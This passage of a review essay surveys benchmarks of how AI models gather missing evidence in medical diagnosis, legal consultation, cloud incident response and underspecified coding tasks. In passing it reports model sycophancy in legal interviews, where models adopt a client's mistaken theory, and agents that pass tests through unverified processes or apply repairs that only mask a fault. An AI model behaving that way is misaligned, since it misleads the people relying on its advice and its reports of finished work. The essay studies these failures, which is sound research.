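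Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether an AI system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. That is a fair question, but the study shows only that these systems solve difficult written cases better than a generalist working alone, not that they would outperform the group of doctors who would actually investigate such a patient.

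The text format probably favours the models as well. All findings are written descriptions, so nobody has to read an X-ray, notice that a patient looks frightened or examine an abdomen. The researchers suggest adding images in future work. Patients' own words are missing too. When the system asked the 63-year-old woman to describe her problems in her own words, the reply included "orthopnea requiring three pillows". Orthopnea is the medical term for breathlessness when lying flat, and a real patient would more likely mention only the pillows.

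SDBench cases also begin with a short summary that reflects a doctor's work, even though Dominic King of Microsoft told Reuters that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". The opening for the 63-year-old woman already includes the thickened tissue around her heart and vessels, which doctors had found on scans. The benchmark therefore starts partway through an investigation, after someone has decided which findings are important.

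The format may also affect the gap between doctors and AI. In the emergency-room study by Brodeur and colleagues, the model received the patients' information without having to request it, and its lead over the physicians at triage was 12 to 17 points, compared with 33 for the hospital cases in SDBench. The models, patients and scoring all differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having to request evidence, but it is a reason not to treat 33 points as a general measure of the gap.

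### The missing full-information comparison

SDBench can't measure how much models lose by having to gather their own evidence, because the preprint has no condition in which a model gets the complete case at once. The project's website also describes only the sequential test. The preprint does include a version of MAI-DxO, called Instant Answer, that diagnoses from the opening of the case alone. Comparing it with the full panel shows how much the gathered evidence helps, but not how much useful evidence the panel missed or misread.

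Results from other studies can't fill the gap. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, AMIE received NEJM conference cases in prepared form, yet its first ten suggestions included the right diagnosis less often than o3's single answer was right in SDBench. This doesn't show that hiding the evidence helps, because the models are different and an SDBench model can order the decisive biopsy, whereas the written presentation of a conference case usually stops before the decisive result.

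The same difference makes a full-information condition hard to design. If the complete case includes the biopsy report, the model may only have to read the diagnosis, but without the report the model has less evidence than it could have obtained by asking. One solution would be to give the model all the findings from a finished SDBench conversation in a single prompt and ask for a new diagnosis. If it did better than in the conversation, the difference would come from how it handled evidence over several turns. If it did equally badly, either it had failed to ask for something important or it could not interpret the findings.

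Two earlier medical benchmarks, CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic, could measure how much accuracy models lose when an exam-style case becomes a conversation with a simulated patient, which SDBench can't. In both, models were less accurate in conversation than when they received the same cases as written questions. AgentClinic also let the model order tests. Their cases are much simpler than SDBench's, and the models they tested are now old, so we can't infer much about current systems from the size of those losses.

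The first large test of this kind on real hospital records used patients with one of four common abdominal diseases, including appendicitis. Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert (2024) released the dataset as *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making*, drawing on the same hospital database as SDBench's emergency cases. Their group tested open models on 2,400 patients, once with the relevant information supplied and once with the models having to request it. The models did worse when they had to request information, and they also did worse than doctors. They were from the Llama 2 generation, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful because it used the same patients in both conditions.

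MIRA, a 2026 system from a research group in Dresden, uses the same database with newer technology. It questions a simulated patient and works inside a simulated hospital record system, which is closer to a doctor's daily work than a chat with a gatekeeper is. Its cases cover few diagnoses, so they test routine hospital work better than they test rare diseases. Each patient has one main disease, which leaves out patients with several conditions at once, whom Kesmen and colleagues found especially difficult for models.

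Whether a case comes from real records or was carefully written, a model may order a test that was never run, and the evaluators must then refuse the request or invent a result. Studies with living patients avoid this problem, and some have begun. 凤凰网 describes a feasibility study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which 98 patients discussed their symptoms with Google's AMIE from home before a clinic visit, while a doctor supervised. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital by having it question people in the emergency waiting room and comparing its judgement of who needs care first with doctors' independent assessments. The waiting room should include people with minor complaints, so this test could provide the first evidence on how often MAI-DxO raises a false alarm. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, also mentions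 a trial at the Mayo Clinic.

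## Legal intake and consultation

A legal consultation starts with the client's own story, whereas SDBench cases start with a summary that reflects a doctor's work. Clients often don't know which parts of their story matter.

An intake interview is the first conversation between a possible client and a lawyer or legal aid office. The interviewer has to find out whether a deadline is running and where the dispute arose, because the location determines whose law applies. A free legal aid office also checks whether the applicant qualifies for help. Any lawyer has to rule out a conflict of interest, such as already representing the other side. The interviewer spends the rest of the interview looking for the facts that decide which legal rule applies.

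### An invented eviction case

This illustrative case uses invented rules. A landlord who is owed rent must give written notice at least 14 days before going to court, or 30 days if a public programme pays part of the rent. The period starts when the notice reaches the tenant. If the landlord goes to court too soon, the court dismisses the case and the landlord has to start again.

A tenant explains that she is two months behind, that the notice is dated 1 March and that the landlord went to court on 20 March. She asks whether he can evict her. The answer depends on two facts she hasn't mentioned:

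| Notice reached her | Rent subsidy | Days of notice | Days required | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | No | 19 | 14 | The notice is long enough, so try to agree a repayment plan |
| 9 March | No | 11 | 14 | Ask the court to dismiss the case |
| 1 March | Yes | 19 | 30 | Ask the court to dismiss the case |
| 9 March | Yes | 11 | 30 | Ask the court to dismiss the case |

Asking "When did the notice reach you, and how?" reveals the service date. The tenant may have been away and found the notice taped to her door on 9 March. Asking "Does anyone else pay part of your rent?" reveals the subsidy. It works better than "Is your tenancy subsidised?" because she may know that the housing office pays the landlord without thinking of it as a subsidy.

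An adviser may be able to tell from one answer that the notice was too short, but needs to know both when it arrived and whether there is a subsidy before calling it long enough. A model that asks about the date, learns that the notice arrived on 1 March and recommends a repayment plan has committed too early, even if there turns out to be no subsidy. Early in the interview, the adviser should also ask when the court papers arrived. If the tenant has seven days to reply and six have passed, the reply has to come before the rest of the interview.

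*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people leave key facts out of requests for legal advice. Sixteen students each wrote 50 requests, reading about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes and then describing it from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Each case depended on two key details. At least one was missing from 44 per cent of the requests by students without legal training and 21 per cent of those by law students, although the two groups' requests were of similar length. Real clients know their own cases better than these students did, so the percentages may not apply to them, but the gap suggests that legal training helps people recognise what to mention.

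### Early tests of consultation

LeCoDe, a 2025 Chinese benchmark, uses real consultation dialogues and scores models on both their clarifying questions and their advice. *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) simulated six legal settings, from consultations to criminal trials, and tested 17 models.

In one setting, a member of the public asks the model general legal questions. In another, the questions concern a specific incident, and the model has to ask for the details. GPT-4o scored 69.7 out of 100 on yes-or-no questions in the general setting and 55.9 in the specific one. On open questions, it scored 62.7 in the general setting and 45.1 in the specific one. The settings use different questions, so the need to ask for details may not explain the lower scores.

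GPT-4o did much better when it interviewed a plaintiff and drafted a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. It scored 89.9 for content. It still had to plan the content and question the plaintiff, but the document's fixed format guided it. Some of the required facts, such as names and addresses, are also easy to get right.

Legal aid screening has a similar structure because the office sets the eligibility criteria in advance. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) combined logical rules with language models to recommend whether applicants qualified for free help. The best of eight models reached an F1 of 0.82 while keeping wrongful rejections low. Wrongful rejections are the more serious errors because someone turned away may not come back, while staff can still catch an ineligible applicant later. The models are now old, and eligibility is only one part of intake.

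### The same disputes with facts missing

Most legal benchmarks, including the widely used LegalBench, supply a finished set of facts. *LexPilot* compares that format with consultation on the same disputes. The researchers took 432 Chinese civil judgments, 12 from each of 36 common types of dispute, and produced two consultation transcripts for each judgment. One contains the full facts from the plaintiff's side. The other has the same number of turns but omits details critical to the court's reasoning. A language model drafted the transcripts, and two legal experts corrected them.

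Ten models then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the plaintiffs' 657 claims. They made predictions under three conditions: from the incomplete transcript alone, from the incomplete transcript after asking a simulated client up to three questions, and from the complete transcript. The score is a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement with the court. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" counts four times as heavily as an error of one category.

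| Model | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, with questions | Complete | Share of the gap closed by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 | 32% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 | None |

Across all ten models, asking questions closed only about a quarter of the gap. Scores after questioning were still 23.84 per cent lower, in relative terms, than scores from complete transcripts.

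Poor questions explain part of that shortfall. When the researchers required models to ask a question, Claude Opus 5 did best, asking a useful one in at least one of two attempts in 74 per cent of cases. The three closed models struggled most when the missing detail concerned an amount of money.

But another experiment shows that better questions would not have closed the whole gap. The researchers showed three models the missing facts and had them write questions to bring them out. Each model then predicted the verdict in a fresh conversation, using only the resulting dialogue. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557. Its original loss from the missing facts was 0.215, of which its own questions had recovered 0.087. Questions that obtained every missing fact recovered another 0.039, leaving 0.089 unexplained. *LexPilot* suggests that the way the dialogue presents the facts may matter. The complete transcripts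 may also contain other useful facts, because the experts added anything the drafts had left out. The figure of 23.84 per cent therefore overstates the harm done by poor questions.

The models scored lower when the dialogue contained irrelevant questions than when it contained none. With three rounds of questions that missed the decisive facts, Claude's score fell from 0.431 to 0.386, and the other two models showed similar drops.

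The models also had trouble judging when to ask. Given a prompt that let it either ask or predict, Claude Opus 5 treated 16 per cent of incomplete consultations as ready for a verdict and 39 per cent of complete ones as incomplete, so its more common mistake was delayed commitment. In a pilot study where no such prompt is described, GPT-5.4 and two other models explicitly recognised that information was missing in only 4 to 7 per cent of incomplete consultations, and went straight to a verdict in 34 to 41 per cent. Most of their other replies were general advice, some of which explained how the outcome would depend on the missing facts. That can be a reasonable answer when the client isn't there to reply.

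Leaving out facts is also different from describing them in plain language. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests of three leading models on LegalBench scenarios rewritten in the words ordinary or distressed clients might use. One model was almost unaffected, while another did steadily worse as the language became less expert. Distressed wording sometimes helped by emphasising an important point.

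### Recognising that a decision must wait

Some legal tests check whether the model notices that facts are missing, but don't let it ask for them. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used training materials from Colorado's labour department to write unemployment benefit cases. Some applicants were clearly eligible, some were clearly ineligible, and in the rest an official would need more facts to decide. One case involves a worker dismissed for using drugs at work. The law sets five requirements, and the researchers withheld the fact needed to check one of them.

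Four commercial AI platforms averaged only 15 per cent accuracy on the cases with missing facts, even though they had access to the relevant law and official guidance. They usually gave a yes-or-no decision instead of answering "inconclusive". More elaborate prompts improved accuracy on these cases but also made the models withhold decisions in clear cases.

A checklist method did better. The model first lists the requirements in the law and guidance, *R*, and the facts in the case, *F*. The gap is then

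G = the requirements in R that F does not adequately support

The model decides only if G is empty, and otherwise names what is missing. This method was 89 per cent accurate across all the cases. It depends on the right list of requirements, which Colorado's guide provides for each way of losing a job. In the eviction case, an adviser who doesn't know about the subsidy could work through the 14-day checklist, find no gap and still give the wrong advice.

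*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) covers more kinds of law. It has 58 complete legal questions and 144 versions with important facts missing, drawn from 24 US jurisdictions and annotated by practising lawyers. Its main score, F2, gives more weight to recall than to precision, so overlooking a missing fact lowers the score more than naming an unnecessary one. None of ten leading models scored above 0.46, and median recall was 0.44, so a typical model identified fewer than half of the missing facts. Models tended either to hedge on everything or to invent assumptions and answer from them.

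These two studies, like *LexPilot*, compare complete and incomplete versions of legal problems. *LexPilot* also lets the model ask for the missing facts and measures whether the replies improve its prediction.

### Clients who misunderstand their own case

A client may mention every important fact and still draw the wrong conclusion. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates such clients in 461 cases from Chinese and US courts. Legal experts wrote two versions of each fact, one as the client believes it and one as the court saw it, and the two conflict for about two-thirds of the facts. The simulated client knows only the client's version. The tested model interviews the client for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo. A panel of language models scores the interview and memo against both versions.

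In one case, a factory worker named Huang signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day he left hospital. He thinks the agreement is invalid because the factory pressured him, but the court record supports a different argument, that the agreement was grossly unfair. The factory had applied for official recognition of the injury the day before he signed, without his knowledge, and a later examination found a lasting disability that entitled him to far more. An appeal court cancelled the agreement as grossly unfair. To reach that argument, a lawyer has to ask when Huang signed, who had applied for recognition and when, and when he learned how serious the injury was. One tested model instead followed Huang's theory and misstated the payment as 40,000 yuan.

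GPT-5.5 did best of 26 models. It collected 84 per cent of the facts but asked only 58 per cent of the questions the experts considered necessary. In its memos, it interpreted 58 per cent of the facts correctly and addressed 54 per cent of the legal points. The interviews supported 93 per cent of the memos' claims.

The researchers attribute much of the gap between collecting and interpreting facts to *sycophancy*, which here means adopting the client's view without testing it. In a dispute over performance pay, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95 per cent of the facts and invented nothing, but it accepted the client's theory of unpaid wages without first checking whether the employer had ever promised the bonus. However, a model that didn't know the relevant law could get the same scores. Having the models write memos from the court's version of the facts would help separate the two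 explanations, but the main experiment has no such condition.

The researchers also varied the client's manner while keeping the facts the same. Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to talk than with cooperative ones. The drop was smaller with argumentative clients, probably because they still volunteered information. A test with only cooperative clients would therefore make models look better than they are.

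### Why legal answers are hard to score

In most of the medical cases, evaluators can compare the answer with an established diagnosis, but legal answers are often contested even when everyone has the same facts. In Huang's case, the first court treated the settlement as voluntary and the appeal court cancelled it. A lawyer who told him beforehand that the outcome was uncertain would have given good advice, but would get no credit on a benchmark that accepts only the final ruling. Even with complete transcripts, no model in *LexPilot* scored above 0.65. Without scores from human lawyers on the same task, it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the models and how much from cases that were hard to predict.

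The right answer also varies by place. If the eviction case were in a state that required only ten days' notice for an unsubsidised tenant, the tenant who received notice on 9 March would lose her defence on otherwise identical facts. Current tests cover this variation unevenly. *LexPilot* and *Ready Jurist One* use only Chinese law, and the US cases in *DLawBench* come from federal courts, although state courts handle most evictions. There is therefore little evidence on everyday disputes outside China.

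Clients can also distort the truth, so a model can't treat their replies like laboratory results. *LexPilot* tested a mild version of this problem. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.450 when the client gave a mistaken or incomplete answer and corrected it on the next turn, and to 0.478 when the client was vague until the model asked again. Both tests are easier than many real interviews, because the client supplies the truth without the model having to detect a falsehood.

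A tenant might insist that she never received a notice that she had thrown away. A careful adviser would ask for messages or photographs and consider what the landlord could prove. *PLawBench* (2026), another test of legal practice, reviewed 183 low-scoring consultation responses and found that models often failed to pursue the evidence needed to support key facts. *LexPilot* does little to test this skill because its simulated client normally answers from facts the court established after hearing both sides, whereas a lawyer at a first interview has only one side's account.

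## Incident response and fault diagnosis

When a website fails, much of the evidence is already stored because modern software constantly records its own activity, whereas a legal adviser depends on what the client remembers and chooses to mention. The software's records, called *telemetry*, include metrics (regular measurements such as memory use), logs (time-stamped messages from each program) and traces (records that follow one user's request through every program that handles it).

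An incident usually starts with an automatic alert, for example that pages are loading slowly. The engineer on call queries the telemetry, compares possible causes and applies a fix. The search for the original fault is called *root cause analysis*. Security analysts investigate a suspected break-in in much the same way but also have to contain it, for instance by disabling an account.

Incident response differs from a medical consultation in two ways. First, the evidence exists from the start, but there is too much of it to read. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, found that half an hour of telemetry took up about 2 GB, far more than fits in a prompt. An AI agent therefore has to choose what to read, so this is a form of active inquiry in which the agent queries a database instead of a person. Second, the response can change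 the system and erase evidence, as restarting a server can.

### A slow checkout page

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an outage in which a disk fault on one storage computer showed up only as slow responses elsewhere. The AI agent blamed an advertising service that always produced many errors and never examined the storage computers.

In an example with invented numbers, an online shop's monitoring system raises an alert at 14:05 because the checkout page takes 2.4 seconds to load instead of 0.3.

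| Query | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in each service since 14:00 | 40 a minute in advertising, almost none elsewhere | Advertising looks like the cause |
| Advertising errors an hour earlier | 39 a minute | These errors are normal |
| Trace of one slow checkout | 2.1 of the 2.4 seconds go on waiting for the database | The delay starts in the database or something it depends on |
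| Number of database requests before and after 14:00 | No change | Extra traffic is not the cause |
| Disk delay on each of three storage computers | Up from 2 to 90 milliseconds on computer 1 at 14:03, no change on the others | The disk on computer 1 is the likely cause |

The last query separates the symptom from the cause by comparing the disk with its own earlier behaviour and with two similar disks. It shows that the disk slowed down before the alert. If all three disks had slowed together, the engineer would look for something they share, such as a network connection. An agent that stopped after the trace and blamed the database would be nearly right, but the engineer still wouldn't know what to repair.

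### Benchmarks built from recorded incidents

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this skill. It has 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online shop, with 68 GB of telemetry. In each task, the model gets a half-hour window and must identify some combination of the faulty component, the start time and the reason. It gets a point only if every requested item is right, with a one-minute allowance on the start time. Three engineers removed failures they could not explain from the telemetry, so the evidence should be sufficient for every remaining case.

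When OpenRCA was first released, Claude 3.5 had the best result, 11.3 per cent, using an agent that wrote and ran code to search the files. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9 per cent. RCAFlow, a 2026 harness that follows troubleshooting documents, did slightly better with an older model, DeepSeek-V3. The scores that Gopal and Krishnan quote for RCAFlow work out at 130 of the 335 failures solved, or 39 per cent. Without its knowledge base, it solved only 40 failures. In November 2026, *DataTrace* still reported scores well under half for strong models.

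*ITBench-AA* (2026), by Artificial Analysis and IBM, uses 59 incidents from IBM's original ITBench benchmark. The incidents occur on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. The model explores a saved snapshot for up to 100 turns, then lists every component it considers a root cause. It scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct.

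In one incident, a network rule blocked all traffic to a shop's front end. A model would score 1 for naming only the rule, 0.5 for naming both the rule and the failing front end, and 0 for naming only the front end.

Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026 with 47 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored 46. A model could score 50 per cent without missing a cause, if it always found the single true cause but always added one symptom. Longer investigations did not produce better scores. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 turns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 and scored 30 per cent. Models that kept investigating often added symptoms to their list of causes, or added the tool that the testers had used to create the fault. Penalising models for naming the tool is debatable, since a real engineer would want to know about a program designed to break the network.

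*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests security investigation using 57 tables of logs from a controlled Microsoft cloud environment. The benchmark links related pieces of evidence in a graph and uses the graph to generate 7,542 questions. Each question gives the agent one piece of evidence and asks for another, which the agent has to find by querying the tables. For example, it might start from a suspicious sign-in and have to identify the computer the intruder reached next. The graph gives each question a definite answer, but all the questions come from one environment, so they shouldn't be counted as thousands of independent break-ins. The format also doesn't test whether an agent knows when to contain an intruder, only whether it can follow a trail of evidence.

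### Finding the evidence or understanding it

The usual way to test whether a model failed to find evidence or failed to understand it is to put all the evidence into one prompt. This is impossible in incident response and fault diagnosis, so researchers have given the model a selection of the evidence instead.

Xu and colleagues had engineers pick the 53 most useful of 1,263 metrics. Claude 3.5 solved 18 of the 335 failures with these metrics and 13 with 53 metrics picked at random. Better evidence hardly helped, but the test is weak because the engineers' 53 metrics were the same for every failure and the prompt still ran to about 100,000 tokens.

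Gopal and Krishnan designed a stricter test with GPT-5.2. A program extracted unusual readings in advance, and every version of their system received the same ones. On one copy of the online shop, the faulty component had unusual readings in 69 of 70 failures, and in 65 of them a reading fell within a minute of the true start time. The model solved only 12. Healthy components can also have unusual readings, so the evidence may not always have identified the faulty one, but the model clearly wasn't failing just because it lacked data on that component.

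Knowing what the readings meant helped much more. The researchers gave the model the right answers for that copy of the shop, had it trace the evidence for each one, and turned the results into rules for telling faults apart. On a second copy of the shop, these rules raised the number of solved failures from 11 to 28 out of 78. Rules the same model wrote from only the list of faults and metrics raised it to 15.

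Removing a prescribed five-step procedure also seemed to help, raising the number from 11 to 22 when no rules were given, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the gain came from dropping an instruction to favour the component that went wrong first. Timing did help in the checkout example, but the OpenRCA faults follow one another closely, and Gopal and Krishnan suggest that the first unusual readings in a window are often left over from the previous fault.

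*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) gave six open-weight models ready-made alerts for each failure. The models either received a full map of the system or had to use tools to look up its connections. The best model, Qwen3-32B, ranked the right component and type of fault first in 31 per cent of cases with the map and 29 per cent with tools. On the harder online shop from OpenRCA, the figures were 2 and 4 per cent. Leaving out the alerts based on traces often improved accuracy, so extra evidence can distract a model. These models are far weaker than current ones, but they had serious difficulty understanding the evidence even when they didn't have to find it.

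### What goes wrong during an investigation

*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,675 OpenRCA runs by five models. The most common error was misinterpreting the data, which occurred in 71.2 per cent of runs. The agents also skipped a relevant component or metric in 63.9 per cent, mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9 per cent, and accepted a finding without checking it against another source in 18.6 per cent. Even the best model solved only 12.5 per cent of the failures, so there were too few successes to show which errors mattered most.

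All five models used the same agent design, and Kim and colleagues blame that design because the main errors appeared in every model. The models could also share the same weaknesses. Lu and colleagues tested both explanations by varying the harness and the model. They used 500 of the 1,430 incidents in RCABench, which *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) introduced out of concern that simpler tests overstate performance. With the same Qwen model, nine harnesses named a correct service in 42.6 to 79.6 per cent of incidents. Switching one of the best harnesses from Qwen to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its accuracy from 79.2 to 90.0 per cent, so both the design and the model matter. (These scores are much higher than those on OpenRCA partly because the agent has to name only the service.)

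The researchers then classified the errors in all 154 failed runs of that harness. A run could contain several:

| Error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the supposed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Never checked the resources of a specific component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Never compared the readings with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Confused the two sides of a connection between services | 86.0% | 61.5% |
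| Blamed the most conspicuous anomaly | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Kept an early theory despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |

Early fixation affected about a third of the failures, but unread and misread evidence were more common. Failed runs were also longer than successful ones, averaging 50.7 rounds versus 43.1 for Qwen and 38.2 versus 30.5 for Claude. This looks different from the early stopping in medical tests, though harder incidents probably take longer anyway. A long investigation can still end in premature commitment, since an agent could run fifty queries on the checkout and advertising services without ever checking a disk.

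Fixation may be especially harmful. In the study by Riddell and colleagues, runs that fixated on one explanation or failed to revise a contradicted claim were at least 45 per cent less likely to include a correct answer. This is a correlation, and it relies on GPT-5's identification of the errors.

Correct answers can rest on poor evidence. Lu and colleagues report that agents on OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to OpenRCA, identified a correct service 76.0 per cent of the time but followed a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5 per cent. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) also describes correct diagnoses by agents that had not collected all the relevant evidence.

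Lu and colleagues used their list of errors to build two safeguards. One gives the agent an overview of the available data before its first query. The other reminds it of common mistakes at the start and makes it check its draft diagnosis against the evidence. On 400 incidents from another benchmark, accuracy rose from 43.5 to 52.5 per cent, and each safeguard contributed about half of the gain. In a second set of incidents, agents left fewer links untested but confused the two sides of a connection about as often as before. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to consider more hypotheses, it searched more widely but continued to misread what it found.

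### Repairs that change the system

AIOpsLab, a framework from Microsoft and several universities, lets agents work on a running cloud system with deliberately introduced faults, where they can damage the evidence, as they can't in a recording. It scores whether they detect a fault, locate it, explain it and repair it. On Microsoft's *Leaderboard*, the top agent, OpsAgent, detected every fault, located 60 per cent, explained 83 per cent and repaired 67 per cent. Another agent, FLASH, repaired 55 per cent but explained only 36 per cent, so it may have fixed some faults without understanding them. However, these percentages match 6 and 4 out of 11 problems, so the difference is small. Both agents use GPT-4, and their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

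A repair can also seem to work without fixing the fault. In the checkout example, restarting the checkout service might clear a queue of waiting requests and make the page fast again for a few minutes. The alert would stop, but the disk would still be slow. To verify the repair, the agent has to check that the disk delay returns to normal and stays there. Before restarting the storage computer, the agent should also save any information held only in memory, because that information might explain why the disk slowed down.

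Software agents can pass tests without following a sound process. *DataTrace* cites AgentLens, a study of such agents in which 0.5 to 23.2 per cent of passing runs, depending on the model, had reached the fix through a chaotic or unverified process.

During a computer break-in, preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the damage. Switching off an affected computer may stop the intruder, but it erases the computer's memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's program. Disconnecting the computer from the network usually preserves the memory, though the program may keep damaging files on that machine. Copying the memory first saves more evidence but gives the intruder more time. Unlike in MedEVM, waiting has a real penalty, so a good decision depends on how fast the damage is spreading. A benchmark for this skill would have to score both whether the response works and how much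 evidence survives it.

Some newer tests examine the wider effects of repairs. *InfraBench* (2026) checks the system's state after the agent stops, including whether neighbouring services still work. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) keeps a system running while faults overlap, so an agent may have to separate the effects of a new fault from those of an earlier one. A survey, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), recommends giving agents more authority only after tests at the new level of authority show that systems recover without unacceptable side effects. By that standard, a high score on OpenRCA could justify letting an agent suggest a cause to an engineer, but not letting it restart servers on its own.

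## Underspecified software tasks and unfamiliar environments

An agent investigating an outage has a clear goal, which is to find the fault or restore the service. In other agentic tasks, part of the goal is missing. A user may request a software change without saying exactly what the new version should do, and in an unfamiliar environment there may be nobody to explain the rules.

### Requests that leave out details

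Suppose a user tells a coding agent to stop old orders from appearing in a report. The request doesn't specify which file produces the report, but the agent can search the code to find out. It also doesn't specify whether "old" means more than 30 days or more than a year, and only the user can clarify that. If the agent assumes 30 days, its code may run without errors but hide orders the user wanted to see.

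*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents handle such gaps, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the code, and automatic tests check the result. GPT-4o shortened each report, leaving out most of the error messages and code samples. In the *full* setting, the agent gets the original report. In the *hidden* setting, it gets only the short version and can't ask questions. In the *interaction* setting, it gets the short version and can question a simulated user who has the original.

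In the first experiment, the prompt for the interaction setting required agents to ask questions. All six models solved more problems in this setting than in the hidden setting, but fewer than with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-report score, compared with 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V2 and 54 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

These percentages make the recovery look larger than it was. If a model solves 50 per cent of problems with full reports, 25 per cent with short ones and 40 per cent after asking questions, it has reached 80 per cent of its full score but regained only 60 per cent of what it lost. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, so an agent that asked well could learn details the original report left out. The remaining shortfall therefore comes from how the agents asked and how they used the replies.

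The size of the original loss is less certain. The short reports are vaguer than most incomplete reports from real users, which tend to include more code and error messages. But Qwen 3 Coder filled some gaps with what it had learned in training about these public projects, which it couldn't do with a company's private code.

### When agents ask and when they assume

Unless the prompt mentioned asking, the models almost never asked. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model either the full or the short report and let it decide. The mildest prompt told the model that it could ask if anything was unclear. A firmer one told it to check that it had everything it needed before proceeding, and the strongest told it that asking was critical to success. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of short reports on which the model asked, and the second is the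 percentage of full reports:

| Model | Mild prompt | Firmer prompt | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked clarifying questions about most of the short reports and few of the full ones under every prompt. Llama asked more when the prompt encouraged it, but it asked about full reports as often as short ones, so it wasn't detecting missing information. Qwen 3 Coder never asked and always made assumptions instead, although it was one of the strongest models in the group at programming.

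The researchers counted only questions from the first three turns, because agents that start without asking rarely recover later. This cutoff could penalise an agent that reads the code before deciding what to ask, which is often the better approach. When questions were compulsory, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about four questions per problem. Qwen asked six, some of which it could have answered from the code, and obtained only slightly more information.

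Asking good questions didn't make up for weak programming. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from their questions, but Sonnet solved 39.6 per cent of the problems and Haiku 26.8 per cent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a model uses the replies. But when each model's score is compared with its own score when given the full report, Haiku did about as well as Sonnet, so the simpler explanation is that Haiku is worse at coding.

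A missing detail also matters only if it changes the program. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, and uses the results to train models to ask for the important ones. This comes closer to measuring the value of information than counting questions or the amount of new text in the replies.

Some users mention some of their preferences only as a conversation develops. *UserBench* (2025) simulates this with travel planning. The model starts with the basic details of a trip and has to choose from a database of options, some of which suit the user better than others. When the model asks about an aspect of the trip, the simulated user hints at the related preference. For example, a traveller might say "I always get lost changing planes" instead of asking for a direct flight.

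If the conversation goes several turns without progress, the simulated user volunteers a preference at random. The test therefore combines active inquiry with staged release. A model that asks poor questions can still learn the traveller's preferences by stalling, so evaluators have to record which ones it elicited itself. Repeating the conversation with plainly stated preferences would show how many bad bookings came from missed hints.

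### Learning the rules by acting

In the coding and travel tests, someone has the missing information and can answer questions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of puzzle games in which the agent has to discover everything by acting. Its developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the agent a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The agent is prompted to win the game but isn't told what counts as winning or what the actions do.

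In an invented game whose rules the agent has to work out, the first level contains a blue square, a white ring and a row of green bars. The agent presses a key, the blue square moves left and one bar disappears. A second key moves the square right and removes another bar, so the bars probably show how many moves remain. When the square reaches the ring, the level ends. On the second level, reaching the ring does nothing until the square has touched an orange block. An agent that took "reach the ring" as the whole goal has to revise its theory, and every move it makes based on the old one uses up a bar.

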